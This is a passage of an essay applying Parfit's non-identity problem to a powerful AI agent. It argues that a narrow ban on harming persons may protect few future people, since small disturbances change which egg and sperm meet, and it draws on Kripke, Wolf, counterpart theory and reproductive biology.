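# How a powerful agent's choices decide who will be born, and whom a ban on harming persons then protects

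## The argument and the terms it uses

The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with an act that leads to worse lives, when the people who live those lives would otherwise never have existed. Philosophers have worked on it since the 1970s, mostly in cases about parents, energy policy and the climate. The same reasoning applies to an artificial agent whose acts affect millions of lives at once. A ban on harming people is an obvious thing to build into such an agent, but it may protect far fewer people than the designers intended.

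Suppose a city lets an AI system set its railway timetable, and the system shifts each evening train by a few minutes. Some commuters now get home earlier and others later, so they have sex at slightly different times. Two people who would have shared a carriage for years and eventually married never meet. A year later, roughly as many babies are being born in the city as would have been under the old timetable, but many of them are different babies, from different eggs and sperm. Nobody chose this or could say which children would have been born under the old timetable.

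The case is invented, but the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed to a real one in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983). The miners' strike of 1974 caused British television to close down an hour early, and this, he wrote, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He made the remark in parentheses, as something he took to be obvious, and offered no count.

### The argument

Applied to a powerful AI, the reasoning has five premises and a conclusion.

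1. A person could not have come from a different egg and sperm.
2. Small disturbances to people's lives change which egg and sperm meet.
3. The changes spread, until they have altered the identity of nearly everyone born later.
4. A superhuman agent (one that can do far more in the world than any person or organisation) causes such disturbances widely and constantly.
5. A narrow prohibition on harm forbids only making someone worse off than that same person would otherwise have been.
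6. So a narrow prohibition covers almost no one beyond the people already conceived when the agent acts.

Suppose somebody born seventy years after the agent acts suffers because of what it did. Applying the prohibition means comparing how this person fares with how the same person would have fared if the agent had refrained. If the first four premises are true, the person would then almost certainly never have existed. Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, imagines three people, Xerksis, Yolanda and Zak, who live in a polluted far future. In the nearest possible world where their forebears stop polluting, none of the three is ever born. They are therefore not better off in that world, and if harming people means making them worse off, the pollution has not harmed them.

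Parfit argued that the conclusion holds whether or not bringing people into existence can benefit them. If it cannot, a life worth living is still no worse for the person than never existing. If it can, the act that led to that life benefited the person. The word "almost" in the conclusion allows for later-born people who would have existed despite the disturbance, and for people whose lives are so wretched that they are, in Parfit's phrase, "worse than nothing".

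Parfit's own example compares two nuclear disasters. In the first, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so his laziness leaves the victims worse off than they would have been. In the second, a community chooses the riskier of two energy policies because it gives a somewhat higher standard of living for two hundred years, and a similar catastrophe follows. But the policy also changed who married whom and when they had children, so these victims would never have lived under the safer policy. A ban on making people worse off therefore covers the technician's negligence but not the community's choice. In the argument about AI, the agent is in the community's position because its choices also affect who will be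 born.

The community, or the agent, may still have done something wrong. Parfit denied that a wrong needs a victim, and he was inclined to think the objection to the risky policy was just as strong as the objection to the technician. A person can accept all six steps and still condemn what the AI did, but they will need a principle other than the ban on harming persons.

### Where it came from

The part of the argument about births dates from the 1970s, and Gregory Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, credited Adams, Parfit and Schwartz with discovering it independently. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), used it against the view that population policy should consider only effects on particular people, and called it the Identity Objection. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz (1978), in *Obligations to posterity*, accepted a conclusion Parfit found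 indefensible, that we owe our distant descendants no lasting benefits. According to Partridge (1998), in *Should We Seek a Better Future?*, Schwartz spoke of "disappearing beneficiaries" and believed that about six generations were enough to replace everyone. Robert Merrihew Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, came to the argument from theology. Leibniz had told people who were angry at God for not replacing Adam and Eve after the fall that they would not have existed if God had done so. Adams extended the thought to energy policy and to the First World War, without which his own parents would probably never have met. Kavka called the underlying fact the "precariousness" of existence, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* still uses. In the same journal issue as Kavka's paper, Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, separated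 choices that affect who will exist from choices that affect how many. Parfit (1984) gave the fullest statement of the argument in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*. It includes the Time-Dependence Claim, which says that if someone had not been conceived when they were, they would never have existed.

### Who depends on an act, and compared with what

An *identity-affecting act*, such as moving the trains, is one that changes which particular people ever exist. Someone who would never have existed without a given act is an *identity-dependent person* relative to that act, and someone who exists whether or not the agent does it is a *necessary person*. "Necessary" is relative to one act and one alternative, and does not mean that the person was bound to exist. The same person can be necessary relative to one act and identity-dependent relative to another.

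The *first generation* is everyone already conceived when the agent acts, including embryos. They are all necessary people, since the agent cannot undo a conception that has already happened. Some people conceived later are also necessary. In *The Future*, Partridge (2002) describes two ten-year-old boys, James and John, who dig up a container of toxic waste and suffer the same permanent injury. James's father buried the container eleven years before, and James was conceived the next night. If his father had driven to a legal dump instead, he would have had a different child. John's parents lived hundreds of miles away and knew nothing of the burial. James is therefore identity-dependent relative to the burial, while John is necessary, even if he was also conceived after it. By the comparative test, only John has a complaint, which Partridge finds bizarre.

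All these labels depend on a *baseline*, the alternative to which the act is compared. For the trains, the baseline could be the old timetable, another revision, or the city never having bought the system. A girl might exist under either of two new timetables but not under the old one. She is a necessary person when the choice is between the two new timetables, and an identity-dependent one when the choice is between revising the old timetable and keeping it.

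Parfit made the same point in 1976 by contrasting two wordings that differ by one word. A principle might protect people who will exist *whichever* of two things we do, or people who will exist *whatever* we do. He imagined a woman who plans to become pregnant in a few months and learns that her child will have a disability unless she has treatment now. The treatment would not delay the pregnancy, so the same child will exist whichever option she chooses, treatment or no treatment. But it is not true that the child will exist whatever she does, because she could remain childless. The "whatever" wording therefore does not protect the child, and the principle gives no reason on the child's behalf to accept the treatment. The definition of a necessary person follows the "whichever" wording, which applies to two options at a time.

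### Three kinds of choice

Parfit sorted choices by whether exactly the same people would ever live in both possible outcomes, and whether the same number of people would.

| Kind of choice | Same people? | Same number? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | Yes | Yes | Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a century later it cuts a child who would have walked there either way. |
| Same number | No | Yes | A fourteen-year-old girl has a child now, when she could have waited and had a different child with a better start in life. |
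| Different number | No | No | A fourteen-year-old girl who will be sterile within a year has a child now, when her only alternative is to have none. |

The child in the wood does not yet exist when the glass falls, and may be born three or four generations later. Dropping the glass can still harm the child, on the comparative view or any other that Parfit thought worth holding. The argument depends on whether the act changes who is born, however far in the future the victim lives.

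Parfit's 1983 comparison of the two girls shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Each girl gives her child the same poor start, and neither child would otherwise have lived. Parfit thought the girl who could have waited was open to criticism and the other was not. Since the effects on the two children are alike, he based his objection on the fact that the first girl's child is worse off than the one she could have had instead.

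Changing a city's train timetable is almost certainly a different-number choice, because the two timetables would rarely result in exactly the same number of people. Parfit observed that an act that changes who exists seldom leaves the total unchanged. Same-number cases are still useful in argument because they change who exists while keeping the number of people fixed. Parfit also thought that very many ordinary choices affect both who will live and how many, and that people may usually treat them as same-people choices because nobody can predict their particular effects.

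### Side constraints, and why an AI might have one

A deontological side constraint is a limit on what an agent may do, whatever good would result from crossing it. Deontological moral theories are built on duties and permissions that do not rest mainly on how good the consequences are. On the usual reading, a constraint against killing forbids an agent to kill one person even to prevent five other killings, because it limits what that agent does, not the total number of killings. An agent whose goal was to minimize killings in the world would kill the one person.

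*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) gives three reasons why people find such rules attractive for AI. The first is that deontology is popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, it did best among specialists in ethics (philosophers as a whole preferred virtue ethics), and D'Alessandro thinks most of the public favours it too, since most people are religious and religious ethics is largely about duties. The second is that it looks comparatively easy to implement, because logicians already have formal systems for reasoning about obligation and permission, and language models have shown some promise at sorting acts into the relevant categories. The third, and the main one for anyone worried about safety, is that many deontological theories contain strong principles against doing harm, whereas an AI that simply maximises expected good would take a dangerous step whenever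 it calculated that the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms.

Such rules can be strict or moderate. A strict theory always forbids certain kinds of act, even killing one innocent person to save a million. A moderate theory holds that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for conferring a matching benefit, but not infinitely stronger, so killing one to save one is forbidden while killing one to save a million may be allowed. A designer could also keep any moral theory and add prohibitions to it. D'Alessandro's examples include "Never kill people" and a cap on the amount of pain any act may cause. The AI would then choose the option its moral theory ranks highest among those that break no prohibition. D'Alessandro disputes that this layered design settles the matter. He argues more generally that a deontological AI could be dangerous in its own way, drawing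 partly on the "paralysis argument" that standard deontology requires doing as little as possible.

What a constraint against harm forbids depends on what "harm" means. On the *comparative account of harm*, an act harms a person only if that person would have been better off without it. A *narrow person-affecting prohibition*, the rule in the fifth premise, forbids harming particular people in this sense. It is related to what Parfit called the Person-Affecting Principle, "It is bad if people are affected for the worse", but it concerns which acts an agent may perform rather than which effects are bad. The people a prohibition covers are its *protected class*. The narrow prohibition covers the necessary people and any identity-dependent people for whom never existing would have been better.

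## Why a different egg or sperm means a different person

The first premise of the argument is that a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. Biologists can establish which sperm fertilised which egg, but not that a different sperm would have produced a different person, as the premise requires. A girl whose parents send her to another school is still the same girl, so anyone who defends the premise has to explain why a different sperm would have produced someone else when a different school would not.

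### The necessity of origin

The best-known explanation comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in January 1970. Kripke took up an example about Queen Elizabeth II from the philosopher Timothy Sprigge. Suppose a news bulletin announced that the Queen's supposed parents had secretly adopted her. Kripke agreed that the bulletin would contain no contradiction, but he thought this showed only that people might discover they had been wrong about her parents, not that she could have had different ones. He asked whether this very woman, given that she did come from the king and queen, could instead have been the daughter of Mr. and Mrs. Truman.

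Kripke thought the Queen could not have had the Trumans as her parents. They might have had a daughter who resembled her in many ways, and who even ended up on the British throne, but that daughter would have been another woman. Kripke observed that when people imagine how someone's life might have gone, they take the history of the world up to some moment and imagine it going differently from then on. The Queen could have become a pauper, or someone could have switched her with another baby, because she already exists when those stories depart from actual history. It is much harder to tell a story in which she herself comes from "a totally different sperm and egg". Kripke used "parents" to mean the people whose bodies supplied the sperm and egg, so it would not matter if another woman had carried the pregnancy. The general doctrine that a thing could not have had a different origin is called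 the *necessity of origin*. Kripke admitted that people can only become convinced of it by reflecting on how they would describe such cases, and that many will not be convinced.

For ordinary objects he sketched something closer to a proof. Suppose a carpenter makes table B from block of wood A, and could at the same time have made table D from another block, C. Had both been made, there would have been two tables, so B and D are different things. Different things could not have been the same thing. So if the carpenter had used only block C, the result would have been D, not B.

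The last step is open to question because it assumes that a table made from block C alone would be the same table as D in the two-table case. Someone who believes B could have come from either block will deny this and say the lone table would have been B. Kripke claimed only that the principle was "perhaps susceptible of something like proof".

With that reservation, the same reasoning applies to siblings. Suppose that, by an extraordinary coincidence, a woman has two sons four years apart whose genomes are almost identical. They came from different eggs and sperm, and both exist at the same time, so they are two people. If she had had only the younger son, he would not have been the older one. Their genetic similarity makes no difference, because the argument depends on which cells they came from.

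But Kripke's proof requires that making one table not affect whether the carpenter can make the other. Two sperm competing for one egg fail this condition, because only one of them can fertilize it. The two possible children could therefore never exist together, which the proof needs them to be able to do. Kripke's examples all involve wholly different origins, whereas a short delay in conception usually changes only the sperm, so his proof does not cover it.

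### The Time-Dependence Claim and its one-month form

Parfit worded his Time-Dependence Claim to avoid this dispute. The original form makes a person's existence depend on the exact time of conception, which Parfit questioned using his own case. Suppose his mother had conceived a child a few days before or after she conceived him. That child would have come from the same egg but almost certainly from a different sperm, even if the timing had differed by only a few seconds, and so would have had only some of his genes. Parfit asked, "Would this child have been me?"

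Parfit wanted a claim that nobody would dispute, so he left open whether the same egg with a different sperm would have produced the same person. He claimed only that a person whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed. After a month the egg is different as well as the sperm, so people who disagree about the same-egg case can all accept this claim.

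The words "in fact" weaken the claim further. Kripke maintained that the Queen's origin is necessary to her, but Parfit did not maintain that a person's date of conception is necessary to them. Someone might hold that Kant could have been conceived a year later if the same egg and sperm had somehow survived and met then. Parfit's point was that they would not have. If Kant's parents had not conceived that month, no child would ever have grown from that egg and sperm, so Kant would never have existed. This is partly a claim about human reproduction, so philosophers can accept it even if they disagree about whether Kant could have been conceived later.

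Exceptions to the Time-Dependence Claim are easy to construct in a laboratory. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, describes a freezer of fertilised eggs that can start developing at any time, and points out that the claim is false in this setting if the starting date makes no difference to who each egg becomes. One could object that conception has already happened in this case. An egg and a sperm frozen separately and joined ten years late would avoid that objection.

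The *Origin View*, as Parfit called it, is a stronger doctrine. It holds that having grown from a particular pair of cells is a distinctive necessary property of each person. Kant, for example, could not have lacked this property, and nobody else could have had it. This cannot be quite right, because identical twins grow from the same pair of cells. Any fertilised egg might have split, so the problem affects everyone, including people with no twin. Parfit said that the view needed revising and left the revision to others, because he relied on only half of it, the claim that Kant could not have come from a different pair of cells.

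Premise (1) relies only on the claim that a different egg or sperm makes a different person. Identical twins show that the converse is false, since the same egg and sperm can make two people, but the argument about AI does not require the converse. If anything, twins slightly increase the number of people whose existence depends on an act. An act might not change which sperm meets which egg but still affect whether the embryo splits, so that two people exist in one future and only one in the other.

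### Whether a different sperm is enough

In the earlier example, a city shifted its evening trains by a few minutes. One couple get home late, have sex anyway, and conceive from the same egg as they would have under the old timetable, but with a different sperm. A second couple are too tired that night and conceive the following month. If only a different egg makes a different person, the first couple's child is a necessary person, whom a narrow prohibition on harm protects, while the second couple's child is identity-dependent. If a different sperm is enough, both children are identity-dependent. A disturbance then doesn't have to move conception into another cycle to change who is born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a split-second delay would very probably be enough.

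The egg-only view has odd consequences. The sperm normally determines a child's sex, so a daughter would be the same person as the son her parents would have had a moment later. The view also makes the father irrelevant to who is born. If a clinic has one egg and must choose between two sperm donors, the same child results from either choice, with a different father and a different half of its genome. Kripke's discussion of the Queen does not strictly rule out the egg-only view, because he had both parents change at once. But anyone who finds it hard to imagine the Queen as the child of Mr. and Mrs. Truman will probably also find it hard to imagine her as the child of her own mother and Mr. Truman.

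Some readers will also find it too strict to require exactly the same sperm. Two sperm from one man could in principle carry almost the same DNA, and the children they produced from the same egg would be nearly indistinguishable, but on the Origin View they would still be different people. The proof about the tables cannot be used to defend this requirement, because the two children could never both exist.

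The argument about AI can hold on either view, though identities change sooner if a different sperm is enough to make a different person. If the egg-only view is correct, the first couple's son is the same person as the daughter they would otherwise have had. But he will have children with a different partner than she would have had, and from different eggs, so his children will be different people on both views. The egg-only view therefore adds to the protected class mainly children whose parents would have conceived in the same cycle anyway.

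Some religious beliefs are more damaging to the premise. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, begins with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which people believe that unborn souls pester couples until they agree to become parents. If souls existed before their bodies, the same soul could be born from one pair of cells or from another. Wolf grants that the non-identity problem would then be a mistake, and he notes that people who believe in reincarnation hold a similar view. Parfit leaves such beliefs out when he asserts that all plausible views support the Time-Dependence Claim.

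### Wolf on the several meanings of "identity"

Wolf does not believe in Erewhonian souls. He thinks the non-identity problem is a mistake in any case, because "identity" has several meanings and the argument uses the wrong one.

Wolf argues that having the same genes is neither enough to make someone the same person nor required for it. Identical twins share their genes but are two people. A patient whose DNA was altered in every cell by gene therapy would still be the same person, who owned the same house and owed the hospital money. Wolf then asks readers to imagine a child born to their own parents on their own birthday, who looks and acts exactly as they did but has some different genes that make no visible difference. A differently shaped nose would not have made the reader a different person, and Wolf sees no reason why an undetectable difference in DNA should.

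These examples are evidence against the idea that genes fix identity, but weaker evidence against the Origin View, which concerns cells. The patient who has gene therapy still came from the same egg and sperm, so Kripke and Wolf would agree that the patient survives. The Origin View allows that the imaginary child is the reader if the differences arose by mutation after the usual sperm met the usual egg, but not if they came from another sperm. Wolf does not say which happened. Wolf treats the claim about genes as support for Parfit's claim about timing, but Parfit could give up the claim about genes and keep the one about timing.

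Wolf's broader view, which does not depend on genes, is that identity across different possible futures is vague. A person would remain the same person if their important characteristics were slightly different, but not if they were different enough, and in between there may be no definite answer. How much difference to allow depends on the purpose. On the strictest standard, a man who stubs his toe on the way home is a different person from the man who would have arrived unhurt, but nobody uses that standard to decide who must return a borrowed book. On a much looser standard, "John and Mitzi's fourth child" is the same child whichever month they conceive. That standard is specific enough for a lawyer reading a will that leaves money to their fourth child.

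Wolf argues that moral theory should select the standard of identity we use for moral questions. He draws on Parfit's example of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child unless doctors treat it. The other would test women who plan to become pregnant for an untreatable condition that goes away if they wait two months. Each programme would lead to a thousand healthy births a year instead of a thousand births of children with the same disability. Only the first helps children who would exist anyway, but Parfit saw no moral difference between the programmes, and Wolf agrees. Wolf concludes that the right sense of identity is loose enough to count the child conceived now and the child conceived later as the same child. A future person is then whoever fills a certain place, such as the fourth child or the people who will live with the effects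 of a policy.

This would leave premise (1) true in one sense but false in the sense that matters. Wolf accepts that both forms of the Time-Dependence Claim are true on some reasonable uses of "identity". But if the narrow prohibition used his looser sense of identity, a person born seventy years after an AI acted could be worse off than "the same person" would have been, even though that person would have come from different cells.

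Parfit had already dismissed a related idea, which he called the Descriptive View. On that view, a person's necessary properties are their most important distinctive ones, and these do not include having grown from particular cells. In another version, a name such as "Kant" means the person who wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason* and did certain other things. Parfit, the second of his mother's three children, objected that if filling that place were enough to be him, he would have been his own younger sister had his mother not conceived when she did. Wolf replies that his view has no such consequence, because he does not propose a single meaning for all occasions. Being the second child matters if Parfit's mother left something to her second child, but not when someone is assigning credit for *Reasons and Persons*. Wolf adds that Parfit had argued earlier in the same book that no deep further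 fact makes someone the person they are, but then relied on a strict notion of identity when discussing future people.

The reply answers the charge of absurdity, but it does less to meet a complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia that proposals of this kind may be concerned with persons "in name only". We can tell a disabled child that "the couple's child" would have been healthier if the couple had waited. But if the healthier child would have come from a different egg or sperm, it is hard to see what anyone did to *this* child, who has a life worth living and could not have had it otherwise. Wolf would answer that the child may identify with the one who would have been born instead, since the two fill the same place morally. That answer will persuade people who already agree that the two medical programmes are equally good. But Wolf chose his sense of identity to fit that judgement, so he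 cannot use that sense as independent evidence that the child is a victim.

Wolf also leaves unresolved different-number choices, which affect how many people will exist. He writes in a note that he believes there is a natural way to handle them but cannot set it out there. This gap is manageable for a small family but serious for an AI that changes the lives of millions, because nearly all its choices will affect how many people exist. After a few generations, John and Mitzi may not exist either, so no one could be identified as their fourth child. Wolf can still refer to "the future people" as a group, but that does not identify which of them the AI has made worse off.

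According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dasgupta (2018) argues that the word "person" is ambiguous. On this view, there are many entities where there seems to be only one child. The claim that a wrong act must be bad for a particular person is about one of these entities, and the claim that nothing can be bad for someone who would not otherwise have existed is about another.

### Counterparts

David Lewis's counterpart theory offers a more systematic way to loosen the link between a person and the egg and sperm they came from. Lewis held that each individual exists in only one possible world, meaning one complete way things might have gone. On his theory, a woman could have been a historian because some other world contains a *counterpart* of hers, someone suitably similar to her, who is a historian.

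Two papers from 2012 apply counterpart theory to future people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wrigley replaces a strict origin view with a theory like Lewis's to keep certain claims about harm intelligible, and Meacham uses counterparts to address the whole range of problems about population. If another possible child can be the actual child's counterpart, then it can be true that the actual child would have been better off, even though the other child would have come from a different sperm.

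Whether premise (1) then fails depends on which similarities matter most. If coming from the same cells matters most, the child from another sperm is not a counterpart, and the premise stands. If having the same parents and the same place in the family matters most, that child is a counterpart, and the premise is false. Counterpart theory permits both choices, so a philosopher who uses it against the premise still has to defend the choice of similarities.

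One objection is that what happens to somebody who resembles a child does not happen to the child. A counterpart theorist can reply that every claim about what could have happened to a person is about someone who resembles them, including the harmless remark about the historian, and that nobody stops making such claims after learning how the theory explains them. The reply seems fair for two possible first children of the same couple. It is weaker for someone born a century after the act, because in the other future there may be nobody with the same parents or grandparents, and the closest candidate may share little with the actual person beyond a year of birth.

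Jonsson avoids that weakness by not using similarity to pair people. In a simplified model where one person is born at a time, Jonsson pairs the people born at the same moment in different futures. The justification resembles Wolf's. Each pair would have been one person if the choice had not affected who was born, and if effects on identity make no moral difference, we should reason as though each pair were one person. Suppose that if a resource is conserved, everyone has a well-being of 2, while if it is depleted, the first two people have 3 and everyone afterwards has 1. Depletion need not make any particular person worse off. But from the third birth onwards, each person born under depletion has 1 while their counterpart under conservation has 2, and Jonsson concludes that conservation is better.

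A follower of Lewis will object that two people who share only a time of birth are not similar enough to be counterparts. Jonsson concedes that this would be a good objection to a theory about what could have happened to someone, but replies that the pairing is meant to pick out which people it is relevant to compare. Jonsson argues that we affect people in the distant future mainly through their living conditions, so it is natural to think of them as the people of a certain year. This purpose makes the pairing easier to defend, but it also means that the pairing does not challenge premise (1), and the person born in the depleted future still could not have been the person born in the other future.

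Jonsson acknowledges that the model would need a more flexible notion of a counterpart if births came a second earlier in one future. An agent that disturbs many lives will shift most births by far more than a second and change the number of births. If a year has 10,000,000 births in one future and 10,000,003 in the other, pairing people one-to-one leaves three without a counterpart, and the model has no rule for choosing which three.

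## How small a disturbance changes a conception

Whether a late train can change who is born depends on how one sperm, out of about 200 million in a typical ejaculate, fertilises the egg. Biologists have counted the sperm that reach several points on the way to the egg and timed parts of the journey. But nobody can repeat the same conception with a slight delay, so philosophers who claim that a few milliseconds would bring a different sperm to the egg are making an inference.

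### From ovulation to fertilisation

In each menstrual cycle an ovary usually releases one egg into a fallopian tube. Sperm must meet it there within 12 to 24 hours of ovulation, according to the review *Modulation of sperm function by estrogen and progesterone using in vitro experiments*. If none does, the couple's next chance comes about a month later, with a different egg. *Sperm selection in natural conception* (Sakkas, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2015) reports pregnancies from intercourse up to six days before ovulation, so some sperm evidently survive that long in the woman's body.

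The supply of sperm changes slowly. *Protein-Carbohydrate Interaction between Sperm and the Egg-Coating Envelope* puts production in mammals at roughly 1,000 sperm a second, or about 86 million a day. At that rate a man takes a little over two days to make as many sperm as one ejaculate contains. If a couple have sex three days later than they otherwise would, many of the sperm may be new. If they have sex one second later, the testes have added only about one sperm for every 200,000 in the ejaculate, so almost all the same sperm take part. A short delay must therefore affect which sperm fertilizes the egg by changing where the sperm are and how they move.

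A sperm's position matters from the start. The semen lands near the cervix, the entrance to the womb. The first part of it is rich in sperm and may touch the cervical mucus directly, while the rest stays in a pool. Some sperm enter the cervix within 90 seconds to three minutes, but many never do. Sakkas and colleagues describe a five-year study of 11 women in which semen flowed back out after 94 per cent of acts of intercourse, typically about half an hour later.

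The mucus stops sperm that swim poorly, and muscular contractions help carry the rest through the womb towards the fallopian tubes. In 1992, researchers recovered sperm from the tubes of a woman who was having a hysterectomy after artificial insemination. They found at most a thousand of the hundreds of millions inseminated. Sakkas and colleagues think that only tens to hundreds are at the site of fertilisation around ovulation, though they stress that human data are scarce.

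In some mammals, sperm are delayed further because they attach to the lining of the lower oviduct, which releases them gradually. According to the review *Let the female tract choose*, they may stay there for 18 to 24 hours in heifers and survive for 36 hours or more in young sows. Sakkas and colleagues report no such distinct reservoir in women, though in the laboratory human sperm do bind to cells from the fallopian tube. Human sperm can still survive for days, so a woman who has sex on Monday and Wednesday and ovulates on Thursday may have sperm from both days near the egg. A late train on Wednesday could then change who is born, even if one of Monday's sperm would otherwise have fertilised the egg.

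### Selection, chance and milliseconds

The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, write that a difference of "just a few milliseconds" is likely to affect which sperm fertilises the egg. They cite no experiment for this figure and mention only the number of sperm. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, MacAskill instead gives a tenth of a second.

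How easily a small disturbance changes a conception depends on how much chance affects which sperm fertilizes the egg. The large number of sperm is not enough to show that a delay would change the outcome. If one sperm were so much better than the other 200 million that it always reached the egg first, it would still do so after a delay.

Sakkas and colleagues leave open whether the sperm that reach the egg are an elite, or whether any sperm that swims well enough could fertilise it and the outcome is random. Some evidence from fertility clinics favours an elite. In one study, clinicians fertilised more eggs with 20,000 sperm per egg than with 5,000, yet natural conception seems to happen with only hundreds, so the sperm that complete the journey may be better than average. But samples from women's bodies capture only one moment, and many more sperm may pass the egg over the hours when it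 is fertile.

Even strong selection among sperm would leave most conceptions fragile. Suppose the same hundred sperm reached the egg however the couple's evening went, and chance decided which one fertilised it. If the evening went differently, a different sperm would succeed about 99 times in 100. In most mammals, according to *3D in situ imaging of the female reproductive tract reveals molecular signatures*, only 10 to 12 sperm surround the egg. Even if selection always delivered the same 12, a different sperm would succeed about 11 times in 12. The child's identity would be safe only if selection picked the same sperm nearly every time.

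That calculation assumes that the disturbance is big enough to reshuffle which sperm succeeds, which is less obvious when the delay is only a few milliseconds. If everything in both partners' bodies ran five milliseconds late, the same sperm would succeed, because nothing would have changed relative to anything else. But a woman's heartbeat, breathing and uterine contractions do not pause while her partner waits at a traffic light, so ejaculation comes at a slightly different point in each of them. A sperm swims less than its own length in five milliseconds, so this difference would have to grow over the following hours as sperm bump into each other and change direction. It probably does grow, but this is a conjecture about fluids and cells, and counting sperm does not test it.

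The case that a delay changes who is conceived is much stronger for a delay of several minutes. A couple who have sex ten minutes later will not repeat the same movements, and the semen will land and spread differently, by distances far larger than a sperm. The argument about AI can rely on delays of this size, or on couples having sex on a different night, so it does not need the claim about milliseconds.

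### How different the other child would be

A man has 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each sperm normally gets one chromosome from every pair, so there are 2^23, or about 8.4 million, possible combinations. The same number is possible for a woman's eggs, so a couple could produce about 70 trillion combinations. If chromosomes always passed down whole, each of the man's combinations would appear about 24 times in an ejaculate of 200 million sperm. A different sperm would then occasionally carry the same chromosomes as the one it replaced.

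Before a sperm forms, the two chromosomes in a pair swap segments, which is called crossing over. Nautilus' *Imagine the Early You as a Sperm, Swimming Your Way To Fame* reports that Stanford researchers sequenced 91 sperm from one donor and found an average of 23 such exchanges in each. With that much reshuffling, the chance that two sperm carry the same DNA is negligible.

If only the sperm changes, the two possible children share everything they get from the mother and, on average, half of what they get from the father. They are genetically closer than ordinary siblings but much less alike than identical twins, and about half the time one would be a boy and the other a girl. People who think genes matter to identity will therefore usually agree with people who think the particular egg and sperm matter about whether the two would be the same person.

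### How many days an act must alter

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves used the example of driving a car to illustrate how easily an ordinary act can change who is born. A driver will "advance or delay the journeys of countless others, if only by a few seconds" (quoted in Chappell 2023, *The Cluelessness Objection*). If one of those people was going to conceive a child that day, the change in timing may bring a different sperm to the egg.

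How likely this is depends on how many people the driver delays. A convenient unit is the person-day, which is one day in one person's life. If the world has about 8.2 billion people and 132 million births a year, then

8.2 billion × 365 ÷ 132 million ≈ 22,700,

so there is about one birth for every 22,700 person-days. An act that alters that many days, scattered at random, should affect about one conception that leads to a birth. It might affect none or several. The chance that an act altering *n* days affects at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−*n*/22,700), which comes to 63 per cent when *n* is 22,700.

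MacAskill, Mogensen, Wiblin and Harris have offered much lower and much higher figures for the number of days an act must alter. The last two columns of the table apply the rate of one birth per 22,700 person-days to each figure.

| Source of the figure | Days altered | Expected conceptions affected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin and Harris, introduction | 7,500 | 0.33 | 28% |
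| MacAskill, in the interview | 70,000 | 3.1 | 95% |
| MacAskill and Mogensen, footnote | 700,000 | 31 | Almost 100% |

The largest figure, 700,000 days, looks like a slip. MacAskill and Mogensen assume that each person produces one child on average, which is right for a stable population if each parent gets credit for half of every child. The figure should then equal one lifetime, but 700,000 days is more than 1,900 years. In the interview, MacAskill puts a lifetime at 70,000 days, which is still about 190 years. Wiblin and Harris use a more realistic 30,000 days and two children per person, which gives 15,000 days per child. They may have reached 7,500 by halving again because a child has two parents.

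Correcting the footnote strengthens the point about driving. Using the 700,000 figure, MacAskill and Mogensen conceded that probably not every trip to the supermarket changes who is born. MacAskill suggested in the interview that a day of driving around London changes the schedules of thousands or tens of thousands of people. If the number is 10,000, the chance of affecting a conception that day is about 36 per cent. It rises to about 59 per cent if the driver delays people without also delaying their partners, because disturbing either parent's schedule can be enough to change a conception. Drivers are also more likely than the average person to be of an age to have children, which would raise the estimate, though a low birth rate in the city would lower it.

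All these figures assume that a small delay lasts until the couple have sex, but some delays may disappear first. A commuter who loses four seconds at a traffic light can still catch the 18.10 train and get home at the same time. But she may have stood somewhere else on the platform or sat next to someone different, so her evening is unlikely to be exactly the same. If the claim about milliseconds is correct, almost any remaining difference will change which sperm succeeds, but if that takes several minutes, most of the people behind Greaves's driver who conceive that night will conceive the same children as they would have anyway.

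The footnote also allows for effects that build up. A small change to someone's day probably changes the next day slightly too, and if the difference lasts for the rest of their life, it will affect every child they go on to conceive. On that assumption, an act that altered the lives of a handful of young adults would probably change who is born, even if it didn't directly affect anyone on the day of a conception.

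The new railway timetable changes when the city's trains run, so its effect does not depend on tiny delays persisting. If it shifts the evenings of a million people by several minutes, and they have children at the world's average rate, it affects all of the roughly 44 conceptions a day among them that lead to a birth.

### Embryos and fertility clinics

Embryos that exist when an AI acts belong to the first generation, and freezing can delay their birth by decades. But a frozen embryo may never become a child. If a clinic has five embryos in storage and a delay leads it to transfer the third instead of the first, a different child is born. That child existed when the AI acted only if an embryo is already the person it will become.

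Even with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a small disturbance before the egg and sperm meet can change who is conceived. When a clinic puts thousands of sperm in a dish with an egg, the disturbance can affect which sperm gets in. When a technician picks up a single sperm and injects it, a moment's delay may put a different one within reach. Frozen sperm come from a fixed sample, but that sample still contains a great many. The child's identity would be secure only if the clinic had already set aside the particular egg and sperm to be joined.

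Once embryos exist, selecting among them makes small disturbances less likely to change who is born. A clinic that ranks the same five embryos by the same test will probably choose the same one whether the staff arrive at nine or at ten. Later accidents can still affect who is born. Sakkas and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 7 per cent of the eggs doctors collect for IVF lead to a live birth.

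These exceptions make little difference to the estimate. IVF accounts for a few per cent of births in many rich countries and a smaller share worldwide. Even if IVF accounted for 5 per cent of all births and no small disturbance could change any of them, the number of person-days per affected conception would rise only from 22,700 to about 23,900.

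## How a changed conception spreads through later births

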